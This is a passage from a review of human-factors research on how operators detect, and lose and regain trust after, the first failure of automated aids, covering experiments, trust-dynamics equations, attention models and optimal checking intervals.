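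In a 2014 experiment, Li, Wickens and colleagues tested the trade-off with a single failure. The 36 highly trained participants moved a simulated robotic arm, similar to those astronauts use, past an obstacle to a target. The experiment compared steering by hand, steering with an on-screen line showing the recommended path, and supervising an autopilot that followed the line.

Participants practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six trials with correct guidance. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong. The orange line led into a table, and the autopilot followed it. People steering by hand also had the wrong coordinates. The warning that should have sounded near an obstacle failed too.

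According to Wickens, the autopilot gave the best results on the first six trials and the worst on the seventh, measured by how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone around a hazard. The line alone gave some of the autopilot's benefit on the first six trials and worsened results only slightly on the seventh. A computer model of where people look predicted much the same pattern.

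This is good evidence that more automation can make a first failure more harmful, but it doesn't show a first-failure effect because there was no second failure to compare. Part of the difference may also come from how the arm moves. People who follow a bad line have to push the arm towards the table themselves, and it stops if they do nothing. An autopilot keeps going until someone intervenes, so a moment's inattention does more harm even if people are equally watchful in both conditions.

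In 2025, Bowden and colleagues found nearly the opposite with 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task. The simpler of two aids highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left the person to resolve the conflicts. The more powerful aid resolved conflicts itself. Each person experienced one automation failure.

| Aids the person had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
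|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid only | Resolving aid | – |
| Both | Resolving aid only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | Highlighting aid | 42 points higher |

People who had only the highlighting aid did far worse than those who had only the resolving aid. If the trade-off applied to misses, the highlighting group should have done better, because they still had to deal with every conflict themselves. Bowden and colleagues suggest that they relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look. An aid that does little of the work can still control where a person's attention goes, which makes a conflict it fails to highlight very easy to miss.

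The two experiments may disagree because of where the trouble appears, which the degree of automation doesn't capture. A person guiding a robotic arm is already watching it, so its approach to a table happens roughly where they are looking. In air traffic control, a conflict can appear anywhere among many aircraft, and someone who waits for a highlight may never compare the two aircraft involved.

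Bowden and colleagues' results also suggest that a simple aid can act as a safeguard for a powerful one, as long as the simple aid keeps working. People whose highlighting still worked detected the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds faster than people with no highlighting. They also missed it 8 percentage points less often, a difference of only about four people if the four groups were equal in size. When both aids failed together, having the highlighting made things worse. In a real system, both aids might depend on the same conflict detector, so both would miss any conflict that the detector missed. Designers who add a simple aid as a safeguard should therefore make sure it can't fail for the same reason as the aid it is meant to check.

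Another way to reduce the harm is to show people the information behind the automation's advice. Wickens describes a study by Trapsilawati and colleagues in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a change that would have put one aircraft in the path of another. Half the participants also had a display showing the traffic from the side, with each aircraft's altitude.

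People resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the advice was correct, but the drop was much smaller for those with the side view. The usual radar screen shows traffic only from above, which made it hard to see that a recommended climb would cause a new conflict. The side view may have helped by making the error visible rather than by making people more watchful.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

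Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether existing data of this kind could support design decisions in complex workplaces. They then tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

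The crews carried out operating procedures manually and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew would ideally close another valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault, and it did not reduce their workload. It increased their situation awareness, whereas the trade-off predicts a decrease.

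In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the computer support. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and one that does more might help more. They also objected to measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

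They also objected that the study had only eight crews per condition and did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' opinions. The operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the work as automation increased, which the trade-off predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the criticism about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios, and the effects of automation on response time and task performance were still not significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They also explained that the stuck valve prevented the automated procedure from moving on to its next step. The crew therefore lost the automation's help, although the fault was elsewhere. Whether this counts as an automation failure depends on which of the definitions discussed earlier is used, the narrow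 or the broad.

The larger analysis reasonably answers the complaint about sample size, but the study still shows little about first failures, however they are defined. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and it always first stuck during a routine test, before the plant was in any trouble. By the later scenarios, a stuck valve can't have surprised the crews much. The crews also never had to catch the computer recommending the wrong step, the kind of error that caused so much trouble in AutoCAMS.

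The wider evidence from realistic settings is also thin. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list six studies, including this one. None of those that measured a return to manual control found that more automation made it worse. One was their own earlier nuclear experiment, in which automated procedures improved routine performance and had no effect on performance during failures. But it appears to have had only six participants, who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

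Another was a 2001 simulator study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder. Onnasch and colleagues cite it as an example of the full trade-off, with better performance when the automation worked and worse when it failed, but the list includes only the benefit. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has shown the trade-off to be universal, but their evidence doesn't show that professionals are safe from it, because so few studies have tested professionals with automation that was itself wrong.

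### Meeting failures in training

An employer who can't reduce the automation can still let people experience its failures in training, where the first failure does no damage. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so they can't show whether it would reduce the harm from higher degrees of automation.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in 2008 with 24 people using AutoCAMS. They exposed some of them to rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training. They measured how much of the relevant information people examined before accepting the aid's advice, and whether they followed wrong advice. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more thoroughly, though the researchers warned that the training might not eliminate complacency.

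The training had a clearer effect on checking than on what people did with wrong advice. Some participants still followed a false recommendation, and this error was associated with poor checking. But poor checking did not always lead to the error, so a trainer can't assume that better checking will improve decisions by the same amount.

An experiment with 24 people also can't measure the effect on decisions very well. Suppose there were 12 people in each group, and six untrained people but only one trained person followed the wrong advice. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.07, so even that difference would not be statistically significant.

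In the Berlin group's other 2008 experiment, described earlier, people who had experienced faults that the automation missed during training were better at catching the next missed fault, but not at catching a wrong diagnosis. A training course would therefore have to include missed faults, wrong diagnoses and any other failure its designers can foresee.

### Being told and finding out

Warning people is easier than staging a failure, but a warning alone may not help as much as experience. In the same experiment, the researchers had warned both groups that the aid could fail, so the warning can't explain why the trained group was better at catching missed faults. Some of that advantage may come from the feedback the trained group received.

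Warnings alone did not work well in the other studies. Many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis although they knew the aid was imperfect. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had seen a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle crashed about as often as those who had only read a manual, so watching a failure may not help much if someone hasn't had to deal with one.

These results don't prove that warnings are useless, because none of the studies had an unwarned comparison group, which might have done even worse. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study had been told that the computer would miss a few conflicts, and all of them found the first one it missed, although they had only one screen to watch.

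The warnings were also mostly general. Hearing that an aid is not perfectly reliable doesn't tell a person what a failure will look like, whereas someone who has dealt with a missed fault has seen a reading drift out of range while the alarm stayed silent. A more specific warning could describe this and show which reading to watch. An experiment could test four groups on the same fault after giving each group either no warning, a general warning, this specific warning, or a real failure in training. If the specific warning worked nearly as well as the real failure, trainers could prepare people for many more kinds of failure in the time they have.

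## How quickly do detection and trust recover after the first failure?

Failures in training, like a first failure on the job, are useful only if people stay watchful afterwards. After people notice a failure, they usually trust the automation less, check it more and detect similar errors more often, but these changes may not last equally long. People may be right to trust a good machine as much as before after an isolated error, but if they go back to checking it as little as before, they may miss the next one.

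Detection can improve by the next failure, as it did in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's 2008 AutoCAMS experiment on missed faults. The second missed fault came three faults after the first, or roughly 20 minutes later if the faults came at even intervals. Drivers also respond faster to their second takeover request than to their first. These results don't show how soon the improvement began, because researchers can measure detection only when something fails. Trust is easier to track over time, since an experimenter can ask for a rating after every trial.

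### Trust in a simulated juice plant

Lee and Moray did this in experiments they published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that each participant in the 1992 experiment completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Lee and Moray measured the plant's performance as total output divided by total input.

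Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that transient faults and faults that continued from trial to trial both affected trust over several trials, and a single good trial did not restore it. Later authors describe the speed of recovery in this experiment differently. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, write that trust fell after a fault and recovered shortly afterwards, while Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment as agreeing with their own finding of slow recovery. Both descriptions fit a change that takes several trials.

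Lee and Moray first tried to predict trust from the current trial's performance and faults alone. To allow for memory, they then used this time-series equation:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust on the current trial and T(t − 1) is trust on the one before. The constant φ₁ sets how much of the earlier trust carries over, which is the source of trust inertia.
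- P(t) and P(t − 1) are the plant's performance on the two trials. A₁ is the weight of performance, and φ₂ adjusts that weight for the earlier trial.
- F(t) and F(t − 1) represent faults on the two trials. A₂ is the weight of a fault, which is negative if faults reduce trust, and φ₃ adjusts it for the earlier trial.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

A much simpler rule, with invented numbers, illustrates inertia:

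trust now = 0.8 × trust before + 0.2 × current performance

Suppose trust and performance both start at 10 out of 10. Performance then drops to 0, either for one trial or for good.

| Trust after | Start | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine fails on trial 1 only | 10 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| The machine fails on every trial | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

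In the first row, the gap between trust and performance shrinks by a fifth on each good trial, so it halves in about three trials (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). In the second row, the operator still rates the machine at about 4 out of 10 after four failures in a row. Inertia in trust keeps people from abandoning a good machine after one bad trial, but also makes them slow to give up on a broken one.

Lee and Moray's equation is more flexible, because a fault can have a large immediate effect and a smaller lingering one. If performance stays the same, a fault that lasts one trial changes trust by A₂ on that trial and by A₂(φ₁ + φ₃) on the next. After that, the effect is multiplied by φ₁ on each trial. If A₂ is −2, φ₁ is 0.8 and φ₃ is −0.3 (again invented values), trust is 2 points lower on the trial with the fault, 1 point lower on the next, then 0.8, then 0.64.

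The equation has no term for whether a fault is the first. But with these values, the first of several consecutive faults lowers trust by 2 points and the second lowers it by only 1 more, because trust is already partly recovering from the first. This alone may explain Lee and Moray's finding that a failure after several others had little effect on trust. If so, that finding is weak evidence that people treat a first failure as special.

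Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray's equation includes only one earlier trial because adding more didn't improve the fit. The older trials still influenced trust, since each trust rating already reflects all the ones before it. To predict the trust of fighter pilots in combat, Raeth and Reising replaced the single earlier trial with a weighted average of several. They based this change on their reading of the literature, so it doesn't show that pilots have longer memories than the juice plant operators.

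Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. They also doubt that it applies much beyond the original experiment, because it needs a measure of performance and a record of faults. A juice plant provides both, but an alarm that stays silent for a year gives the operator almost no performance to judge.

### One wrong diagnosis

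Manzey and colleagues tracked trust, checking and errors together in their second AutoCAMS experiment, in which they stopped the simulation to ask people what they had seen. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by another wrong one. The other two groups had the same sessions without the early error. The researchers told everyone that the session would last two and a half hours, so nobody could guess when it would really end.

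In the two-hour groups, people rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. The early error sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible half an hour and five correct diagnoses later. Trust rose slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the group that had seen no error. That group's trust had been rising until the aid made its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the two hours, which reduced trust to slightly below its starting level.

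Manzey and colleagues estimate that people needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a wrong one. But the last rating before the second error came after only 15, so the researchers didn't observe full recovery.

People who had seen the early error kept checking more than the others, even after regaining some of their trust. Over the two hours, they opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and this difference did not shrink significantly from one block to the next. This is a good reason not to substitute trust ratings for records of what people do.

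The difference in checking was small, partly because even the people who had seen no error checked a lot, as the experimenters had told them to. People whose work suffers each time they stop to check might return to their old habits sooner.

The benefit is less certain for decisions than for checking. The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
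|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 people who had not seen an earlier error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues found this difference significant with a chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.049, so the difference could have been non-significant if one person had decided differently.

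Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one person, which is consistent with the protection having worn off. But the increase from no errors to two among people with an earlier failure could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.49). The gap also narrowed because people without an earlier failure did better after the longer run, and there is no reason to expect a longer faultless run to make them more careful. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. Their checking records support this, but we can't tell from the decisions whether the protection lasts even two hours.

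The trust ratings also bear on the earlier question of whether the first failure reduces trust more because it is the first or because it follows a faultless run. The second error in this experiment came after 20 correct diagnoses, a much longer run than the few practice trials before the first. It reduced trust considerably, but by less than the first error had, which suggests that being first matters. This evidence is limited, though, because trust had not fully recovered before the second error and so had less room to fall, and Manzey and colleagues report no separate test of the difference between the two drops.

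### Why trust falls faster than it returns

Under the simple 0.8 rule, trust rises towards good performance as quickly as it falls towards bad performance. But *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that wrong advice from an automated aid changed people's trust more than correct advice did. The 75 participants studied a series of images and then picked out the ones they had seen, over 40 trials. On each trial, they made a choice, received the aid's advice, made a final choice and rated their trust.

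Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. An operator who catches the first failure in time may therefore lose less trust in the automation than one who misses it and sees the damage.

Guo and Yang (2021), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a running tally. Each success adds to a positive count, each failure adds to a negative count, and the predicted trust is the positive share of the total. They estimate the weights of successes and failures separately for each person. Suppose someone starts with a positive count of 9 and a negative count of 1, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 5:

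| Event | Positive count | Negative count | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| First failure | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| After 5 successes | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| After 20 successes | 29 | 6 | 83% |
| Second failure | 29 | 11 | 73% |

These invented numbers follow much the same pattern as Manzey and colleagues' ratings, with a sharp fall, a slow and incomplete recovery, and a smaller second fall. The 0.8 rule can't produce the smaller second fall. It restores trust almost fully after 20 good trials, so the second failure lowers trust by about as much as the first.

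The tally model predicts that a long faultless run reduces the trust lost at the first failure, whereas the usual account predicts that it increases the loss. The first failure lowers trust by 30 points here because the person has little experience with the machine. The same failure would lower trust by only about half a point for an operator with a positive count of 1,000 after years of faultless service. Experimenters could test these predictions by varying how long the automation works before its first failure and asking for a trust rating immediately before and after it.

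People also differ a great deal in how their trust changes. Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 people working with simulated drones. Some people's trust stabilized as the model predicts, some people's kept rising and falling, and others distrusted the drones throughout. An average recovery time may therefore describe few individuals well.

### Do people give up on good automation?

A person who loses too much trust may stop using a machine that is still better at the task than they are. Lee and See use *calibration* for how closely trust matches what the automation can do, and *distrust* for trust that falls short of what it can do. They mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

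Whether people make this mistake also depends on their self-confidence. In the juice plant, the choice between automatic and manual control depended on both people's trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own ability to do the job. Lee's model, which combined these two ratings with each person's general bias for or against automation, accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. This suggests how an overreaction could last. Someone who takes over after a failure gets practice, which may make them more confident, and they may then stay in manual control even after their trust has returned.

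Habit could have a similar effect. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automatic control also carries over from one moment to the next. The rule for preference has the same form as the 0.8 rule for trust. When both carry over, people's choices lag behind their trust. They may keep using a machine for a while after they begin to doubt it, and keep avoiding it after the doubt has passed.

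Checking automation more often is a milder reaction than rejecting it. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation more closely the less they trusted it, and worked by hand when they distrusted it. In AutoCAMS, one early error seems to have led only to more checking. People who had seen the error opened a few more readings but took no longer, on average, to verify a diagnosis. Rejecting the aid would have meant much more work, so participants had little incentive to overreact.

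Clearer evidence that people ignore good advice comes from automation that failed many times. In two experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, people judged whether a picture made of coloured squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that recommended an answer. The colours were split 51 to 49. For one group, the aid was right half the time at first and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was perfect, but trust still fell. Another group started with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, and their trust rose until the aid became perfect and then levelled off.

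The first group's falling trust is less irrational than it looks, because nobody told participants whether their answers or the aid's were correct, and the colours were so evenly balanced that people could hardly see the aid improving. An operator who always learns the outcome might recover trust sooner.

The second group got only 80 to 85 per cent of the answers right in their last 150 trials, even though the aid was perfect throughout them. There were only two possible answers, so they must have rejected correct advice 15 to 20 per cent of the time, despite their higher trust ratings. Earlier errors may have taught them to overrule the aid, but people who had never seen it fail might have overruled it just as often. These people had also seen dozens of errors, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would respond after seeing one.

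### When the first failure goes unnoticed

All of these recovery curves start from a failure the person knows about. In Guo and Yang's model, an operator who didn't notice an automation miss would count it as a success, and their trust would rise.

Some failures reduce trust even when the operator doesn't recognise them. A faulty pump in the juice plant could lower the output, and operators might trust the controllers less without knowing why output fell. This is one reason Lee and Moray's equation needs separate terms for performance and faults. In a monitoring task where a missed fault has no visible effect, operators have no drop in output to notice.

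Average ratings combine people who noticed the failure with people who didn't. If half of a group notices and drops from 9 to 5 while the other half stays at 9, the average falls to 7, which nobody gave. Manzey and colleagues did not report separate recovery curves for people who spotted the early error and people who followed it, but those who followed it probably found out soon afterwards, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair.

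Learning about the first failure late can be enough to help people catch the next one. In the 2008 experiment on missed faults, the 22 per cent who overlooked the second fault seem to be two people out of nine. If so, at least five of the eight who had overlooked the first fault caught the second. Many of them had probably noticed the first one eventually, as the reading drifted further out of range.

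Automation that gets slightly worse without ever breaking down is harder to learn from. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how 60 people responded to an aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, people first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. They then checked its answers for another 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse. The aid started out 75 or 90 per cent reliable, then stayed at that level or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

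The table gives the chance that a typical participant had reported a decline, calculated from the model Tan and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Drop in reliability | After 20 trials, from 75% | After 20 trials, from 90% | After 100 trials, from 75% | After 100 trials, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 5% | 3% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 14% | 14% | 91% | 94% |

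Tan and colleagues summarise their results with a threshold, the drop in reliability at which people have an even chance of reporting a decline. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75 per cent and 4.6 for the one that started at 90 per cent. They suggest that a good early record makes people more likely to dismiss the first extra errors as bad luck.

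People were readier to report a decline in the less reliable aid whether or not one had happened, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that they judged that aid more accurately. After 100 trials, a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline in the less reliable aid when there had been none, compared with 9 per cent for the more reliable one. The thresholds for the first 20 trials, 18.2 and 15.7 points, are uncertain because no participant experienced a drop of more than 10 points.

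A 10-point drop in reliability also increases errors proportionally more when the aid starts out more reliable. Errors double, from 10 to 20 in every 100 trials, if the aid starts at 90 per cent, but rise by only two-fifths, from 25 to 35, if it starts at 75 per cent. This may be why reports rose more steeply with the size of the drop when the aid had started out more reliable.

Even when the aid's error rate doubled, the chance that a participant had reported the decline reached one half only after about 40 trials, when the aid would on average have made eight errors instead of the four that people had learned to expect. These participants were checking each answer, knew what the aid's errors looked like and had been told to watch for a decline. An operator with other work to do would probably take longer, and would be relying on the worse automation in the meantime.

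## Do operators miss the first failure because they do not expect it?

According to the expectancy account, a person who has watched a machine work perfectly for an hour misses its first failure because they have correctly learned that it rarely fails. People look where and when they expect something to happen, so they glance less often at a display that never shows anything new. The first failure makes them expect failures more, so they look more often again and catch the next one.

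There is good evidence that expectation affects what people notice. In *Great expectations*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013) had people do a tracking task by hand while monitoring the edges of the display for alerts, which were more likely in some places than in others. People took longer to detect alerts in the unlikely places and missed more of them. Clutter and distance from the centre of view also impaired detection more in those places. Making alerts more conspicuous isn't a complete remedy. The task and the rest of the display also affect whether an alert captures attention (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*), and there may be no alert at all when automation misses a fault.

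### A formula for where people look

The best-known model of this kind is SEEV, named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe a version in MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person working with a machine. The model gives each part of the scene a score for how strongly it attracts the eye. A common form of the formula is:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

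- P(A) is the pull of area A. Dividing it by the total for all areas gives the share of looks that A should get.
- S is salience, or how much the area stands out. A flashing light has high salience.
- EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head there from where the person is looking now. It has a minus sign because effort puts people off.
- EX is expectancy, or how likely the person thinks it is that the area will show something new.
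- V is value, or how much that information matters to the task.
- The small letters s, ef, ex and v are weights that the modeller chooses.

Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, which makes a large difference for rare failures. In an example with invented numbers, an operator has a tracking window (S = 1, EF = 0, EX = 5, V = 3) and a set of engine gauges (S = 1, EF = 1, V = 4), and all the weights are 1.

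| Expectancy for the gauges | Share of looks at the gauges, adding | Share of looks at the gauges, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (something often happens there) | 44% | 43% |
| 0 (nothing ever happens there) | 31% | 0% |

A model that adds the terms for expectation and importance predicts that operators who expect nothing from the engine gauges will still look at them fairly often, because engines matter. If the model multiplies the terms instead, it predicts that these operators will stop looking altogether, however disastrous a fault would be. The choice therefore partly determines how large a first-failure effect the model predicts.

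Expectancy can also mean either how often people expect a display to change or how likely they think a failure is. Modellers often use the first meaning, which goes back to John Senders's work on how people watch instruments. The two can differ, since engine gauges change constantly without anyone expecting a failure. In the model of the robotic arm described earlier, both kinds of expectancy reduced looking under the autopilot, because the arm moved more smoothly and a failure seemed less likely. A first failure changes only how likely another failure seems. If people neglect a display mainly because it rarely changes, one failure won't remove that reason.

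### From looking to noticing

N-SEEV extends the model to predict whether a person will notice an event. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009), in *N-SEEV*, describe it as a model with an element of chance that predicts how attention divides among the displays, how likely the eyes are to move from one display to another, and how many eye movements a person needs before looking at a new signal. The prediction depends on the signal's salience, its distance from where the person is looking, and the person's expectations and workload.

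In a simple model, a modest change in where people look can substantially change how often they detect a fault. Suppose each look has the same chance p of landing on the faulty gauge, and the fault stays visible for n looks. The chance of missing it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten looks, a person misses the fault 60 per cent of the time if p is 5 per cent, 35 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and 11 per cent if p is 20 per cent.

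The model has done well in some tests. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek compared its predictions with data from two studies of pilots. In a realistic Boeing 747 cockpit, its predictions of how pilots divided their attention had a correlation of 0.85 with the data. In a simpler simulation, its predictions of how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the autopilot's mode display had correlations above 0.95 across conditions.

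The test closest to a first failure used the robotic arm. In *MIDAS-FAST*, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed probability of detecting automation failures. The correlation comes from only three conditions, one for each degree of automation, so its p-value is about 0.16. It would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Three points also make a high correlation easy to get. If a model predicts three evenly spaced detection rates and gets their order right, the correlation will be at least 0.87, whatever the real spacing. Someone guessing the order at random would be right one time in six. The correlation also ignores the size of the rates, so a model that predicted 10, 20 and 30 per cent would score 1 even if the real figures were 50, 70 and 90. The result gives some support to the claim that people look less, and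 so miss more, when automation does more, but it is very little evidence that expectancy is the reason.

### How much should one failure change an expectation?

The account needs the first failure to raise expectancy enough to improve detection. A simple calculation suggests that it might not.

Suppose an operator begins with no idea how reliable the automation is and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*. The chance that the next case will fail is then:

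(failures so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

After 100 faultless cases, the estimated chance that the next case fails is 1 ÷ 102, or about 1 per cent. If that case fails, the estimate rises to 2 ÷ 103, or about 2 per cent. The operator should then think a failure about twice as likely as before, but still very unlikely.

This could explain a large gain in detection if attention depends on the ratio between the expected failure rates rather than the difference. If doubling the expected rate also doubled the chance of looking at the right gauge, from 5 to 10 per cent per look, misses in the stripped-down model would fall from 60 to 35 per cent. If attention depends on the difference, a rise of one percentage point in the expected rate should hardly matter.

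In the AutoCAMS experiment on missed faults, the trained group opened a third more readings than the comparison group, and its miss rate for the critical fault was 18 per cent rather than 80. More frequent looking seems a poor explanation for most of that difference. As a rough estimate, if every reading had offered the same independent chance of spotting the fault, a third more readings would have reduced misses only to about 74 per cent. The extra readings may, however, have been better chosen.

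A different prior might help. The uniform prior treats the operator as if they had already seen one success and one failure. An operator with more faith in machines might start with the equivalent of one success and a hundredth of a failure. After 100 faultless cases, their estimate would be about 0.01 per cent, and a failure would raise it a hundredfold, to about 1 per cent. But under any prior of this form, a failure after 100 faultless cases raises the estimate by less than one percentage point, because it is only one case among more than 100.

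For a larger rise, the operator must believe that the machine can change. Suppose they think that a sound machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a broken one errs half the time. They also think there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that the machine has broken without their knowing. Among a million such machines handling one case each, the 996,000 sound ones would make 996 errors and the 4,000 broken ones would make 2,000, so the chance of an error is about 0.3 per cent. After an error, there is a two-thirds chance that the machine is broken, so the chance of another error rises to about 33 per cent. Sanchez's farmers may have reasoned this way if they took an error to mean that something had broken for good.

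A belief that the machine has broken can explain why operators react sharply to the first failure, but not why the reaction lasts. Each correct case roughly halves the odds that the machine is broken, so after five correct cases the operator would put the chance of another error at only about 3 per cent. Yet in the Berlin experiment, students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were still checking more after many correct ones.

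People don't seem to update their estimates the way the simple calculation assumes. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After every ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. The researchers compared eight models of these estimates for each of 240 students. They found a clear best model for 83 per cent of the students, but it was the simple Bayesian model for no more than 9 per cent of those students in any condition.

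In the most successful model, a person keeps two running estimates of the aid's reliability, a slow one and a fast one. After each case, both estimates move some fraction of the way towards 100 per cent if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. The person normally goes by the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between the two is large enough. In one condition, where the aid was right 90 per cent of the time at first, the average fractions were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average gap needed for a switch was 31 percentage points.

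Applied to someone who thinks the aid is 99 per cent reliable, these values give:

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 99% |
| After the failure | 96% | 64% | 32 points | 64% |
| After one more correct answer | 96% | 77% | 19 points | 96% |

One failure raises the expected chance of another from 1 to 36 per cent, but a single correct answer lowers it to 4 per cent. The gap only just exceeds the threshold, so slightly different values would remove the jump. The students had also met errors regularly and never had 100 faultless cases. Still, the best available model of how people revise these estimates produces the large rise that the expectancy account requires, but most of that rise disappears before the next failure is likely.

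Operators may not hold a numerical estimate of the chance of failure. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a network of simple connected units, a kind of model that can learn without representing a probability of failure. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the benefit of occasionally giving the task back to the operator. These effects can therefore arise without anyone calculating the odds, though the model doesn't show that people learn this way.

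### When it makes sense not to look

If failures really are rare, operators may be right to check the automation less often, as Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures, so a miss alone doesn't prove complacency.

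A calculation like those used to plan maintenance inspections shows how strong this argument is. Let c be the cost of one check, d the cost of each hour that a fault goes undetected, λ the number of faults per hour, and T the number of hours between checks. A fault waits T/2 hours on average before someone finds it, so the total cost per hour is:

c/T + λdT/2

The average loss per hour from checks and undetected faults is lowest when the operator checks every T = √(2c/λd) hours, where c is the loss from one check, λ is the number of faults per hour, and d is the loss from each hour a fault goes undetected. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 hours and each undetected hour counts as much as 50 checks. The best interval is then √(2 ÷ 0.5), or two hours. If an experimenter allowed only ten minutes for a response, an operator who checked every two hours would miss 11 faults out of 12.

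The square root also limits how much one failure should change behaviour. If a failure doubles the expected failure rate, the operator should check about 41 per cent more often. In the ten-look example, raising p by 41 per cent would reduce misses from 60 to about 48 per cent. A sensible operator who begins with a uniform prior should therefore show a rather small first-failure effect.

Moray and Inagaki's argument is a good reason not to infer complacency from a missed failure, but it doesn't show that any particular operator was checking sensibly. Whether an operator was depends on how serious the consequences of a miss are and who bears them, and a student in an experiment loses far less than a pilot would.

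When checking rarely is an operator's best strategy, telling them to be more careful won't help much. If designers need someone to catch a fault within ten minutes, they must make checking easier or provide an independent alarm.

### Changing only what people have been told

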